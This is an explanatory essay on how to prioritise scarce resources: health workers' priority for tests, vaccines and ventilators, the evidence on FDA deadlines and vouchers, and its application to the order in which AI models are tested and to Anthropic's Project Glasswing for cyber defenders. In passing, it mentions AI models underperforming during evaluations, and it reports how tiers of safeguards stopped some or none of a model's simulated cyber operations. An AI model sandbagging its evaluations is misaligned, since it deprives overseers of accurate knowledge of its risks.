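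Almost every job supports some other job, so "essential" could come to cover most of the population, and priority would no longer help anyone decide who goes first. Symons, Matthews and Tobin (2021), in *Why should HCWs receive priority access to vaccines in a pandemic?*, draw the line at regular work that contributes to health care. They would include a driver who regularly collects medical waste and exclude a plumber who comes once to mend a hospital pipe. The line is sensible for a vaccine campaign, although the hospital may need the plumber more than the driver on the day of the repair.

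### Penicillin in wartime

In the 1940s an expert committee, without public input, gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians. According to Persad and colleagues, the committee considered how well the drug was likely to work and how quickly a soldier could return to duty.

Neither criterion measures what a soldier deserves. A doctor might have one course of penicillin and two soldiers who would respond to it equally well. One has spent two years at the front and has an infected wound that will keep him in hospital for months even with the drug. The other is a recruit who has never seen combat and would be back on his feet within days of treatment. Anyone who thinks of medicine as a reward for sacrifice would treat the veteran, but under the committee's criteria the recruit comes first.

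Giving the drug to the recruit is defensible if the recruit's quick return prevents more harm than treating the veteran would. It is much harder to defend if the veteran will die without the drug and the recruit will only recover more slowly. The veteran's claim is then based on need as well as desert, and the army would have to show that a few extra weeks of one recruit's service justified letting the veteran die.

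The penicillin committee's purpose also differed from a hospital's. Treating a doctor produces more medical care, because a doctor who recovers goes back to treating patients, while a soldier goes back to fighting. Persad and colleagues warn that giving medical resources to people whose work is irrelevant to the health problem quietly makes the shortage worse. Funeral directors, for example, might be essential to public health in an influenza pandemic but not during a shortage of intensive care beds. A member of the committee could have answered that winning the war would save lives too. That may well have been true, but it was a judgement about the war, and a committee of experts made it without consulting the civilians who were denied the drug.

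### Reciprocity

Kirk Daffner, a neurologist who served on a Boston hospital's triage team, argues in *Healthcare Providers Should Receive Treatment Priority During a Pandemic* (2021) that health workers should come first mainly because the community owes it to them. He points out that the American Medical Association's code obliges doctors to provide urgent care in disasters, even at greater than usual risk to themselves. If the community expects this of them, he argues, it is obliged to look after them in return. He thinks people would accept this as fair if they had to agree on a rule before knowing whether they would be the doctor or the patient.

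Daffner proposes a modest change to the triage team's scores, which ran from 1 to 8, with lower scores meaning higher priority. He would take two points off for workers who directly care for patients with Covid-19 and one point off for those whose patients might have it. At a minimum, he would use the risk these workers had taken to break ties. Hospital cleaners and grocery workers who ran similar risks would also qualify, but a doctor who only saw patients by video from home would not. *In the name of the greater good?* likewise ties priority to the risky work, so health workers who excuse themselves from duty lose their special claim to protection.

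Symons and colleagues give two possible explanations for the debt owed to workers. Workers may deserve a reward for their sacrifices, or the community may have an unspoken contract with those who serve it. Some people object that doctors knew the risks when they joined the profession. Symons and colleagues reply that, with only four comparable pandemics since 1918 by their count, doctors could not reasonably have expected one on the scale of Covid-19. This reply is weaker for doctors who began training after 2020.

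They also quote the ethicist Marcel Verweij, who argues that workers should have enough priority to bring their risk back to the level of other citizens. This limits what workers are owed in return for taking risks. If front-line staff are three times as likely as others to catch a virus, and masks and vaccines remove the difference, reciprocity gives them no further claim to go first.

*Prioritizing Healthcare Workers for Scarce Critical Care Resources Is Impractical and Unjust* (Antommaria and Unaka, 2021) argues that the extra risk had already shrunk by the time Daffner wrote. In January 2020, health professionals made up 29 per cent of the Covid-19 patients at a hospital in Wuhan. Between March and June, researchers at Duke Health in North Carolina traced infections among its staff. They attributed 22 per cent to the workplace and 38 per cent to the wider community, and could not trace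 the other 40 per cent. Direct patient care accounted for only 30 per cent of the workplace infections, or about 7 per cent of all cases. The untraced cases could raise that figure, but a worker infected outside work has no better claim than anyone else infected there.

Antommaria and Unaka accept that giving staff priority for ventilators may have been right in the first surge. After that, they would rather compensate staff with protective equipment, mental health care, alternative housing and life insurance, none of which lowers another patient's priority. Most of these measures work best before someone falls ill, and life insurance does not help a nurse who already needs a ventilator. They are still a fairer first step because, if they succeed, fewer nurses will need ventilators.

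Members of the public may care more about usefulness than gratitude. Participants in *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens* moderately supported using health workers' exposure to break ties, mainly because they hoped those workers would save more lives later. They were not very supportive when the only reason was to thank the workers. Other people might answer differently, especially if they had just lived through a wave in which many nurses died.

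### Keeping people at work

Emanuel and colleagues add that priority for ventilators may discourage absenteeism. A nurse may be more willing to work on an infectious ward if she knows that the hospital will put her first if she falls ill. The benefit comes from the shifts she and her colleagues work beforehand, so it does not depend on whether she could return to work after weeks on a ventilator.

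For the argument to hold, a hospital would have to establish that some staff are ready to stay at home and that the promise is what changes their minds. Emanuel and colleagues put the argument forward only as a possibility. Better masks might keep more people at work, and would also protect those who never intended to leave. Rewarding people because they might otherwise stay away is also risky, since it gives every other group a reason to make the same threat.

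### Where the three arguments disagree

The table applies each argument to an invented person who needs a scarce treatment.

| Person | Instrumental value | Reciprocity | Keeping people at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retired nurse who caught the virus from patients and will not work again | No claim | Strong claim | A claim only if the promise reassures staff who are still working |
| A vaccine technician who took no unusual risk but cannot be replaced | Strong claim | Little or no claim | A claim only if the technician might otherwise stay away |
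| A cleaner on an infectious ward who is easy to replace | Weak claim | Strong claim on Daffner's view | A claim if cleaners might otherwise stay away |
| A doctor who refused to see infected patients | A claim only if the doctor will now do useful work | No claim | None; priority would reward absence |
| A nurse infected at work who will not recover before the shortage ends | No claim | Strong claim | A claim, because colleagues see whether the hospital keeps its promise |

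Persad and colleagues would reject the cleaner's claim, because they limit reciprocity to people who are irreplaceable and have suffered serious losses. For example, they say reciprocity does not suit vaccine production workers, who neither run serious risks nor are irreplaceable. Yet they also cite, as an example of instrumental value, guidelines that put these workers first for influenza vaccine. The two judgements are compatible if a factory could replace one sick technician but not half its staff.

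Symons and colleagues emphasise cases where the arguments agree. A nurse who treats infected patients has both taken a risk and made herself useful, so a government can vaccinate her early without deciding which moral theory is right. The arguments disagree about people less involved in patient care. A hospital administrator may run a moderate risk of catching and spreading the virus, but Symons and colleagues think the community owes that person nothing more than it owes an administrator elsewhere.

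### Why some ventilator rules refused priority

*Should Health Care Providers Get Treatment Priority in an Influenza Pandemic?* (Rothstein, 2010) quotes a federal projection that 742,500 Americans would need mechanical ventilation in a severe influenza pandemic. Emanuel and colleagues counted about 62,000 full-featured ventilators and 98,000 basic ones in the country in 2020, plus a national stockpile. The patients would not all fall ill at once, but hospitals clearly needed a rule for allocating ventilators. Many ventilator policies written during the Covid-19 pandemic put health workers first, while New York State's guidelines ruled this out.

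The Hastings Center's *Why Health Care Workers Should Receive Priority Care for Covid-19* explains that health workers generally did not receive priority in earlier pandemics because they willingly accept some risk and because those who became ill were not expected to return to work soon enough to help. The essay still supports giving a health worker priority over another patient when everything else is equal. Emanuel and colleagues concede that a worker who needs a ventilator may not return to work, so their case for giving workers priority for ventilators rests mostly on the risk the workers took and on discouraging absenteeism. That case is weaker than their case for priority in tests and vaccines.

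Other ethicists warn that priority for ventilators could deepen distrust of hospitals even if nobody uses the rule, because patients may suspect that doctors wrote it for themselves. Daffner cites Rothstein when raising the worry that a committee of "deciders" would favour its own members. His answer is to extend priority to cleaners, grocery workers and others who take similar risks. This makes the rule less of a privilege for doctors, but the committee would still judge its own colleagues' claims. Only outside members with real power over the rule would remove that conflict of interest.

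Antommaria and Unaka raise a related objection about fairness. Doctors already get favourable treatment when they or their families are ill, while many other essential workers have lower wages, less protective equipment and less access to good care. Giving health workers priority could widen that gap. It would also be hard to apply, because a triage team may have no quick way to check whether a patient from another hospital works on the front line.

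Judgements of usefulness can also come to depend on criteria that have little to do with medicine. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle considered social worth and dependants when they allocated scarce dialysis machines, and the policy favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues quote a critic's remark that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". They also question whether an influenza pandemic would make it necessary to save every legislator. Emanuel and colleagues reported that wealthy, famous and politically powerful people were already getting Covid-19 tests ahead of medical staff. A rule that names senior job titles is easier to abuse in this way than one that names tasks, such as running an intensive care ward at night.

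A large priority group can use up the whole supply. Suppose a town can process 500 tests a day and has 3,500 essential workers. Testing each of them once a week would take every test, leaving none for anyone else. Doctors could not confirm infections in their patients, and health officials could not see where the virus was spreading. Emanuel and colleagues suggest reserving some tests for public health surveillance, which also helps researchers work out who should get other treatments.

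If a government could vaccinate the whole country in about two months, Symons and colleagues think it might do better to start with the elderly. Health workers would wait only a few weeks, and the people most likely to die would be protected sooner.

### Conditions for justified priority

Taken together, the arguments and objections support priority for an essential worker when:

1. The worker's job reduces the same kind of harm that the scarce resource is meant to reduce.
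2. Nobody else could take over the work in time.
3. The resource would make a real difference to that work while the shortage lasts.
4. No cheaper measure, such as better protective equipment, would achieve the same result.
5. The priority group takes only a limited share of the supply.
6. The rule is public, covers tasks instead of ranks, and leaves the final decision to people who do not benefit from it.

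A nurse with a cough who needs a test can meet all six conditions. A nurse who needs a ventilator for several weeks will usually fail the third, and reciprocity can then justify at most a small advantage, such as priority in a tie. The conditions would also exclude a retired nurse, which will seem harsh to anyone who thinks the community still owes her after she stops work. The community can still reward her in ways that do not take treatment from another patient, such as a pension or lifelong medical care.

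The limited share in the fifth condition has no obvious size. A hospital might begin by giving essential workers half of its tests and change that share once it knows how many workers return to work. The sixth condition follows from Persad and colleagues' view that a legitimate system must resist corruption and that people must be able to understand, discuss and revise it.

### When the scarce resource is a test of a model

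These arguments concern patients, and some of them change when evaluators have to decide which AI model to test first. A nurse who takes a Covid-19 test learns about her own health and can act on the result the next morning. A test of an AI model for a hospital's security team examines the model rather than the team, which benefits only if four later steps succeed. The evaluator must clear the model, the developer must release it to the team, the team must have the staff to make repairs, and the repairs must come before an attack. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, there is only about a 41 per cent chance that all four will succeed (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

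An evaluator should therefore ask a security team for more evidence than a hospital would ask of a nurse, because the numerical bonus for defenders is only as reliable as the team's account of what it will repair and who will do the work.

Another reason to test defenders' models early is that a faulty or disobedient one could do unusual damage, since a security team may let a model read its source code and act inside its network. This reason does not depend on rewarding or helping defenders, and it applies equally to any other user who gives a model such extensive access.

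When defenders' models are tested first, the people who lose out are harder to identify than a patient who does not get a ventilator. They are the future users of a model that evaluators tested later or less thoroughly, and the people whom criminals might attack with it. Most of them will never know there was a queue, so they cannot complain about their place in it. This strengthens the case for a public rule on whether defenders' models move up the queue, even where the test questions must stay secret.

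The argument from reciprocity is weaker when the priority group is a company. A security firm's customers have paid it for its work, and its shareholders have seldom risked their health to help others. If the public owes the firm something for past help, it can give the firm money or recognition without delaying the test of a more dangerous model. An unpaid volunteer who has spent years repairing widely used software has a better claim to gratitude, but testing a particular model sooner may be a poor way to thank the volunteer, who might prefer a salary or a colleague to share the work.

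The same applies to a developer that took a commercial risk by giving evaluators unusually deep access to an earlier model. An evaluator might test that developer's next model sooner to encourage other developers to do the same. This would be an incentive and, like promising nurses ventilators to keep them at work, would need evidence that it works. If the developer would have given access anyway, the evaluator has given up a place in the queue without gaining any access.

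The argument for putting nurses first applies better to a developer's own safety-critical staff than to an outside company. If only two people can operate the system that monitors a new model, and both need a tested tool to do so, a delay in testing the tool could leave the model unmonitored. The argument also covers the people these staff depend on, since an engineer who maintains the secure computers may be as hard to replace as the researcher who designs the tests. But the developer can often solve the problem by training a third person. If it has had months to do so and has not, another company's model should not wait longer for an outside evaluator as a result.

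Rank and wealth could also distort priority here. A large bank may employ hundreds of security specialists and know how to apply for early testing, while a rural water company may have one irreplaceable engineer and no time to fill in the form. Evaluators who wait for requests will mostly hear from large organizations. They could correct for this by seeking out small operators and asking each applicant what would happen if its model came a month later.

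The conflict of interest on a hospital's triage committee is likely to be worse in AI testing. The people who know most about which systems need repair often work for companies that sell security products or build models, and an evaluator needs their advice. The evaluator could ask them factual questions, such as how long a repair takes and who else could make it, and leave the ranking to people with no stake in the result. An adviser whose employer had a model in the queue would take no part in that decision.

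Evaluators can use two of Emanuel and colleagues' suggestions with little change. They could reserve a fixed share of expert-days for models that no defender has requested, as some American states reserved Covid-19 tests for surveillance. When two defenders' models have roughly equal claims, drawing lots is fairer than first come, first served, which would favour the developer with the most staff to prepare its application. An earlier release date can also break the tie, unless the developer brought the date forward to gain a place in the queue.

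## Evidence from medicine and drug regulation on priority and deadlines

Hospitals and drug regulators also have to ration tests and reviewers' time. Researchers have studied what happens when hospitals test their own staff first, when a regulator works to a deadline, and when companies can buy a faster review.

### Weekly Covid-19 tests for health workers

Giving health workers the first tests is easier to justify if the tests prevent many infections. Grassly, Pons-Salort and colleagues (2020) estimated this effect with a mathematical model in *Comparison of molecular testing strategies for COVID-19 control*. The model tracks how infectious people are each day after catching the virus, and how likely a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, is to find the infection that day. In the model, about a third of infected people never develop symptoms, and they are half as infectious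 as the others.

If everyone with symptoms isolated and infected nobody while doing so, transmission would fall by 47 per cent. Testing health workers every week, whether or not they felt ill, would then reduce their own contribution to transmission further:

| Weekly testing of health workers | Further reduction in their contribution | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Infected staff isolate 24 hours after the test | 23% | 16–40% |
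| Infected staff isolate at once | 32% | 24–50% |
| 24-hour delay, with a test 15 per cent less sensitive | 19% | 13–35% |

A day's delay therefore makes the reduction in infections nine percentage points smaller, compared with four for the less sensitive test. These figures cover only infections that health workers pass on, so the effect on the whole epidemic is smaller. If health workers caused a tenth of all infections, a 23 per cent reduction in those infections would prevent about 2.3 per cent of the total.

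These estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Earlier models of weekly screening put the reduction between 5 and 24 per cent. Grassly and colleagues said better data were needed on how much health workers spread the virus in hospitals. Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Evaluating the Need for Routine COVID-19 Testing of Emergency Department Staff*, based some of their transmission rates on the outbreak aboard the Diamond Princess cruise ship, where people mixed very differently from staff and patients in an emergency department.

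Hospitals that tested their staff found hidden infections. In April 2020, three British hospitals tested about 2,000 workers without symptoms and found that 2 to 3 per cent were infected. In London, 28 of 396 workers tested positive in one week of March. Many infected staff had no contact with Covid-19 patients, which suggests that they caught the virus from colleagues. In Switzerland, Sanchez-Taltavull, Castelo-Szekely and colleagues (2021), in *Regular testing of asymptomatic healthcare workers identifies cost-efficient SARS-CoV-2 preventive measures*, followed a group of health workers with weekly tests and built their own model from the results. Counts of infected workers do not by themselves show how many further infections the tests prevented.

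Screening healthy-looking staff also takes people off the wards at first. On the London results, 7 per cent of those tested would have been sent home. Testing staff who are already at home with a cough can bring people back. Suppose 100 nurses are isolating with symptoms and ten of them have Covid-19. A PCR test soon after symptoms begin misses about 10 per cent of infections, so 91 nurses could return once they felt well, one of them infected. In *Optimal strategies to screen health care workers for COVID-19 in the US*, Maya, Padda and colleagues (2021) compared six strategies, including no testing, and found that a PCR test alone was the best choice for workers with recent symptoms and saved money.

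The argument that nurses should come first because patients need them depends on how many shifts the tests save. Grassly and colleagues did not estimate that number. A hospital could measure it by comparing staff absences on wards that began testing early with those on wards that began later. Until someone does so, the screening models support early tests for nurses mainly as a way to protect patients and colleagues from infection.

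Evidence about public support is also indirect. The Quebec and Ontario participants who moderately supported using health workers' exposure to break ties were judging access to scarce treatment. People may accept priority for tests more readily, because waiting a day for a test usually harms a patient less than losing a ventilator, but this evidence doesn't show whether they do.

Priority testing needed only a small share of the supply. England had about 35,000 National Health Service staff in intensive care, infectious disease and respiratory medicine. Testing them all weekly would have taken 5,000 tests a day, or 2.5 per cent of the UK's target of 200,000. The number of exposed staff was considerably higher, because hospitals had moved people from other departments. An AI evaluator has much less capacity to spare. If testing a model takes 20 business days, moving one defenders' model to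 the front of the queue uses about 8 per cent of a team's annual capacity.

Apart from their usefulness, health workers also had a claim to early tests because infection was about six times as common among them as in the general British population, so each test was more likely to find an infection. Being intended for defenders does not make a model more likely to have a serious fault. An evaluator should give it the same *p* as a similar model for general use, unless its training or safeguards differ.

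A hospital knows roughly how often a PCR test is wrong and how the error changes with time. Grassly and colleagues considered a policy of tracing an infected person's contacts and isolating only those who tested positive. Testing contacts after 48 to 72 hours worked better than testing them after 24, because very early tests missed too many infections. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint of an AI model may also be testing too soon, but has no comparable data on how long to wait. Some AI models have also underperformed during evaluations, whereas a virus does not respond to being tested.

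The value of both kinds of test depends on what people do with the result. In the model, the benefit of isolation fell from 47 to 23 per cent if people with symptoms cut their transmission by only half. Compliance plays the same role here as *a*, the chance that someone acts, in the formula for expected harm averted. A hospital can tell an infected nurse to stay at home, but most AI evaluators have no such authority over a developer.

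### Drug approvals close to a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, to charge them fees in return for faster reviews. The FDA had 12 months, later cut to ten, to review a standard drug and six months to review a priority drug. It had to meet the deadline for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees also paid for more staff, so the deadlines were not the only reason reviews became faster.

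In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA said it could not reproduce their numbers and prepared a detailed letter to the journal, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency's drug centre, also said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the comparison group of drugs approved at other times was small and perhaps unusual.

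Carpenter published revised figures that July. He acknowledged mistakes that the FDA had found but said that the agency's records also contained errors and that his conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives a new count of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, with a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs, so correcting the dates of only a few could noticeably change the comparison.

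In a later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadline, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

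The study also compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. For drugs approved near the deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning, a prominent notice of serious risk on the label, were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

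Odds can sound more dramatic than probabilities: if 5 per cent of the other drugs later received a black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean about 15 per cent of the near-deadline drugs did. The estimates are very imprecise because serious problems are rare. The published standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges for the odds ratios of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

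The rush itself may not have caused the later problems. Drugs with worrying side effects might take longer to review and therefore reach the deadline more often. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which took even longer, so slow reviews alone do not explain the pattern. Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs that were alike in other recorded ways, but accepted that this could not rule out unrecorded differences.

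Researchers suspect that the harm comes from hurried work at the end of a review, when reviewers write the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector, FDA staff complained that they had too little time for this stage. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs reviewed without them. There was weaker evidence that approval just before the deadline further reduced the chance of a committee review, and this effect was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

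In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli corrected what they called clear errors in the data, added other possible explanations to the analysis, and found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's reply to the 2008 study, so they, like Carpenter, were defending an earlier position. The surge of approvals before deadlines is well supported, and even Throckmorton's objection relied on it, but whether it made drugs more dangerous remains in dispute.

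Regulators also seem to rush when they have no formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe and Asia. December had 15 per cent of the year's approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before major holidays. In China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the West, they rose in the week before Lunar New Year.

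Review deadlines cannot easily explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's reporting year cannot easily explain it either, because it ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending work before a new period begins. In years with few approvals before December, regulators approved especially many drugs that month.

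Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the excess was greater for those approved in the busiest Decembers. The drugs did not seem more novel or harder to review, and companies had not timed their applications to produce the surge. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The estimate relies on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss many cases and include more reports about widely used drugs. The researchers could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they could not say whether the surges did more harm than good.

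AI evaluators and developers' safety teams working to a launch date face some of the same pressures as drug reviewers to finish on time. People notice a missed deadline immediately, but a missed danger may take months to appear and may never be traced to those who overlooked it. Evaluators also use the last days of a test to interpret odd results and write their warnings, so a plan that fills every day with new experiments could repeat the problem FDA staff described.

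However, running out of time has different consequences in drug regulation and AI testing. The FDA approves about 60 per cent of applications, and a drug stays off the market if the agency refuses it or misses the deadline. If an AI evaluator needs another week, the developer can usually release the model anyway.

The drug studies also compare approvals from reviews that usually last months, so an evaluator cannot use them to estimate the gain from extending a test from three days to ten. That gain could be much larger than the gain from a few extra days at the FDA, because three days may be too short even to adapt a test to the model.

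Researchers could study the question directly by linking each model's testing time to later incidents. That would take years, and developers would have to publish testing dates even for models that had no incidents. The published record contains only about a dozen recent testing windows, which is probably too few, since data on 337 drugs did not settle the argument about FDA deadlines.

Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or putting some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for another review before final approval. An evaluator who receives three models in one week could ask developers to stagger their launches. If they refuse, the evaluator could plan to repeat the most hurried test as soon as the rush ends. An open-weight model would need its second test before its weights are published.

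### Priority review vouchers

American drug companies can also buy faster FDA review from one another. Under programmes Congress created in 2007, 2012 and 2016, a company receives a priority review voucher when the FDA approves its drug for a tropical disease, a rare childhood disease, or a threat such as a biological weapon. The company can use the voucher on a later drug for any condition or sell it. A voucher shortens the FDA's target review time from ten months to six.

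Priority review vouchers are meant to encourage companies to develop drugs that would otherwise earn little, by offering them a faster review that they can use or sell. *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 31 vouchers awarded between the 2009 and 2019 fiscal years. Companies sold 17 of them, at known prices from about $67 million to $350 million, or roughly $17 million to $88 million for each month of review time saved.

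Companies had used 16 vouchers by the end of September 2019, on drugs for conditions such as HIV, type 2 diabetes and arthritis. Some of these drugs might not otherwise have qualified for a priority review, which the FDA normally reserves for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. A voucher therefore rewards a company for one useful drug by speeding up the review of a different drug, while the scientific standard for approval stays the same.

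There is little evidence that vouchers lead to new drugs. GAO found 77 relevant articles, but only four analysed data on drug development, and those found little or no effect. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers influenced their decisions. Six described a voucher as one factor among several, and one called it pivotal. Companies that can earn or use vouchers have an interest in keeping the programmes, so their answers deserve less weight than a measured rise in drug development would. The few studies may also have missed an effect, because drugs take years to develop and companies had earned few vouchers.

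Some critics objected that the tropical disease programme did not encourage innovation. RAPS (2020) reports that two researchers and two other interviewees told GAO they wanted vouchers limited to drugs new to the global market. Others suggested requiring companies to guarantee access to the drugs for which they received vouchers. Without such a condition, a company could receive a valuable voucher even if patients struggled to get the drug.

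FDA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2016 that the extra work from childhood disease vouchers interfered with their "ability to set priorities on the basis of public health needs", as quoted by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), an American advocacy group. The FDA also opposed renewing the programme, citing its workload and the lack of evidence that vouchers had produced new treatments, according to Pink Sheet's *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized*. GAO thought it was too early to judge the results.

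A shorter deadline burdens reviewers because they must do the same work in fewer months. Suppose a review takes 3,000 staff hours. It needs 300 hours a month over ten months, or 500 over six. On the six-month schedule, a team with 1,500 hours a month has 1,000 left for its other drugs instead of 1,200. It gets the hours back later, but a more important drug may have had to wait for them. If several companies use vouchers in the same month, the team cannot meet all its deadlines without hiring people or doing less work on each drug.

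The FDA has since started piloting a different voucher, for national priorities, with a much shorter timetable. CSPI worries that reviewers will not have enough time to read the applications, and that the work will pull staff from drugs that matter more to public health, especially if officials award vouchers for political reasons. The group campaigns on drug safety and gives no count of reviews delayed by the pilot, but its concern about staff time matches what FDA officials said about the earlier vouchers.

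A government could copy the idea for AI by giving a voucher to any developer that supplies a tested model free to hospitals or small utilities. The developer would probably save the voucher for its most profitable model. The hospitals would gain from the free model, but the voucher would not get their next model tested sooner, and a riskier model from another company might have to wait. If the aim is to help defenders, the evaluator would do better to give priority to the model they need and forbid the developer to transfer that priority to another model.

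Drug vouchers are valuable because no company can sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval. An AI developer that can release an untested model would pay little for an earlier test. A testing voucher could become valuable if laws or large customers required testing before release, as the EU Code does for many of its signatories' models. Evaluators would then need to limit how many vouchers developers could use in a month, or the richest companies could take most of the testing slots.

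## Cases in which cyber defenders received models first

AI developers choose their first customers, so they can give defenders access to models first without a voucher or a law. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders early or less restricted use of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Policy researchers call this differential access. It gives defenders priority in using a model, which does not by itself change which model an evaluator tests first.

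### How a head start is meant to work

A security team with early access to a model uses it to search a program for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Someone reproduces each finding to check that it is real and judge how serious it is. The team then reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, who write and test a patch. Early access protects users only if they install the patch before attackers get a model that can find the same flaw.

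The slowest step in finding flaws, patching them and installing the patches limits how much defenders gain from a head start. In a hypothetical example, attackers will catch up in 26 weeks and maintainers can patch 20 serious flaws a week, for a total of 520. A model that found 5,000 flaws instead of 1,000 would not change that total, but enough extra staff to patch 30 a week would raise it to 780. If half of the users installed each patch late, they would remain exposed to each flaw until they installed its patch.

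Defenders also want a model that can attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that security teams have long broken into their own systems to find weak points, and criticises AI developers for avoiding anything offensive. A developer who accepts this argument has to check who is asking rather than judge by the task alone, because defenders and attackers may both ask for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw.

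### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

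Anthropic named 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some press reports give only the second number. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* described an initiative with "more than 40 of the world's biggest tech companies". The two groups total at least 52 organisations, which Anthropic later rounded to 50.

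The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included more providers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

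In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. All the tiers of the merged programme include Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out how they differ:

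- Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Companies, universities, public bodies, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply, and a review may take a few weeks.
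- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. It is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers. Existing Glasswing partners move into this tier.

Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multistage cyber operations five times each under every set of safeguards. The safeguards for ordinary customers stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for Defense Access stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. Those for Red Team Access stopped none, and the model completed 34. The safeguards would therefore block most but not all attacks by a criminal who obtained Defense Access under false pretences.

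### How many of the flaws were fixed

Anthropic published its first count on 22 May in a follow-up to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but gave no total for how many they had fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

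Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 apparent flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them, found that 91 per cent were real, and rated 62 per cent as high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

Anthropic's public dashboard, which the open-source security project Openwall (2026) quoted the next day, also included less serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws in total. Subtracting the serious ones leaves 22 patches for 1,066 lesser flaws, or about 2 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the serious ones. Maintainers seem to have started with the most dangerous flaws, so the overall share patched understates how much safer their software became.

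Part of the delay was normal. Finders conventionally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, and the count was taken only six and a half weeks after the launch. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it. But others told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and a few asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Anthropic had yet to report a further 827 confirmed serious flaws.

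Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This average is hard to reconcile with 75 patches for 530 reports unless most of the reports were very recent. It probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which would leave out the slowest cases.

By October the totals had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws found by partners between April and July, and another 5,500 found by Anthropic's open-source scans (CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Developers had released over 9,300 patches, and only 33 organisations had supplied data (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*).

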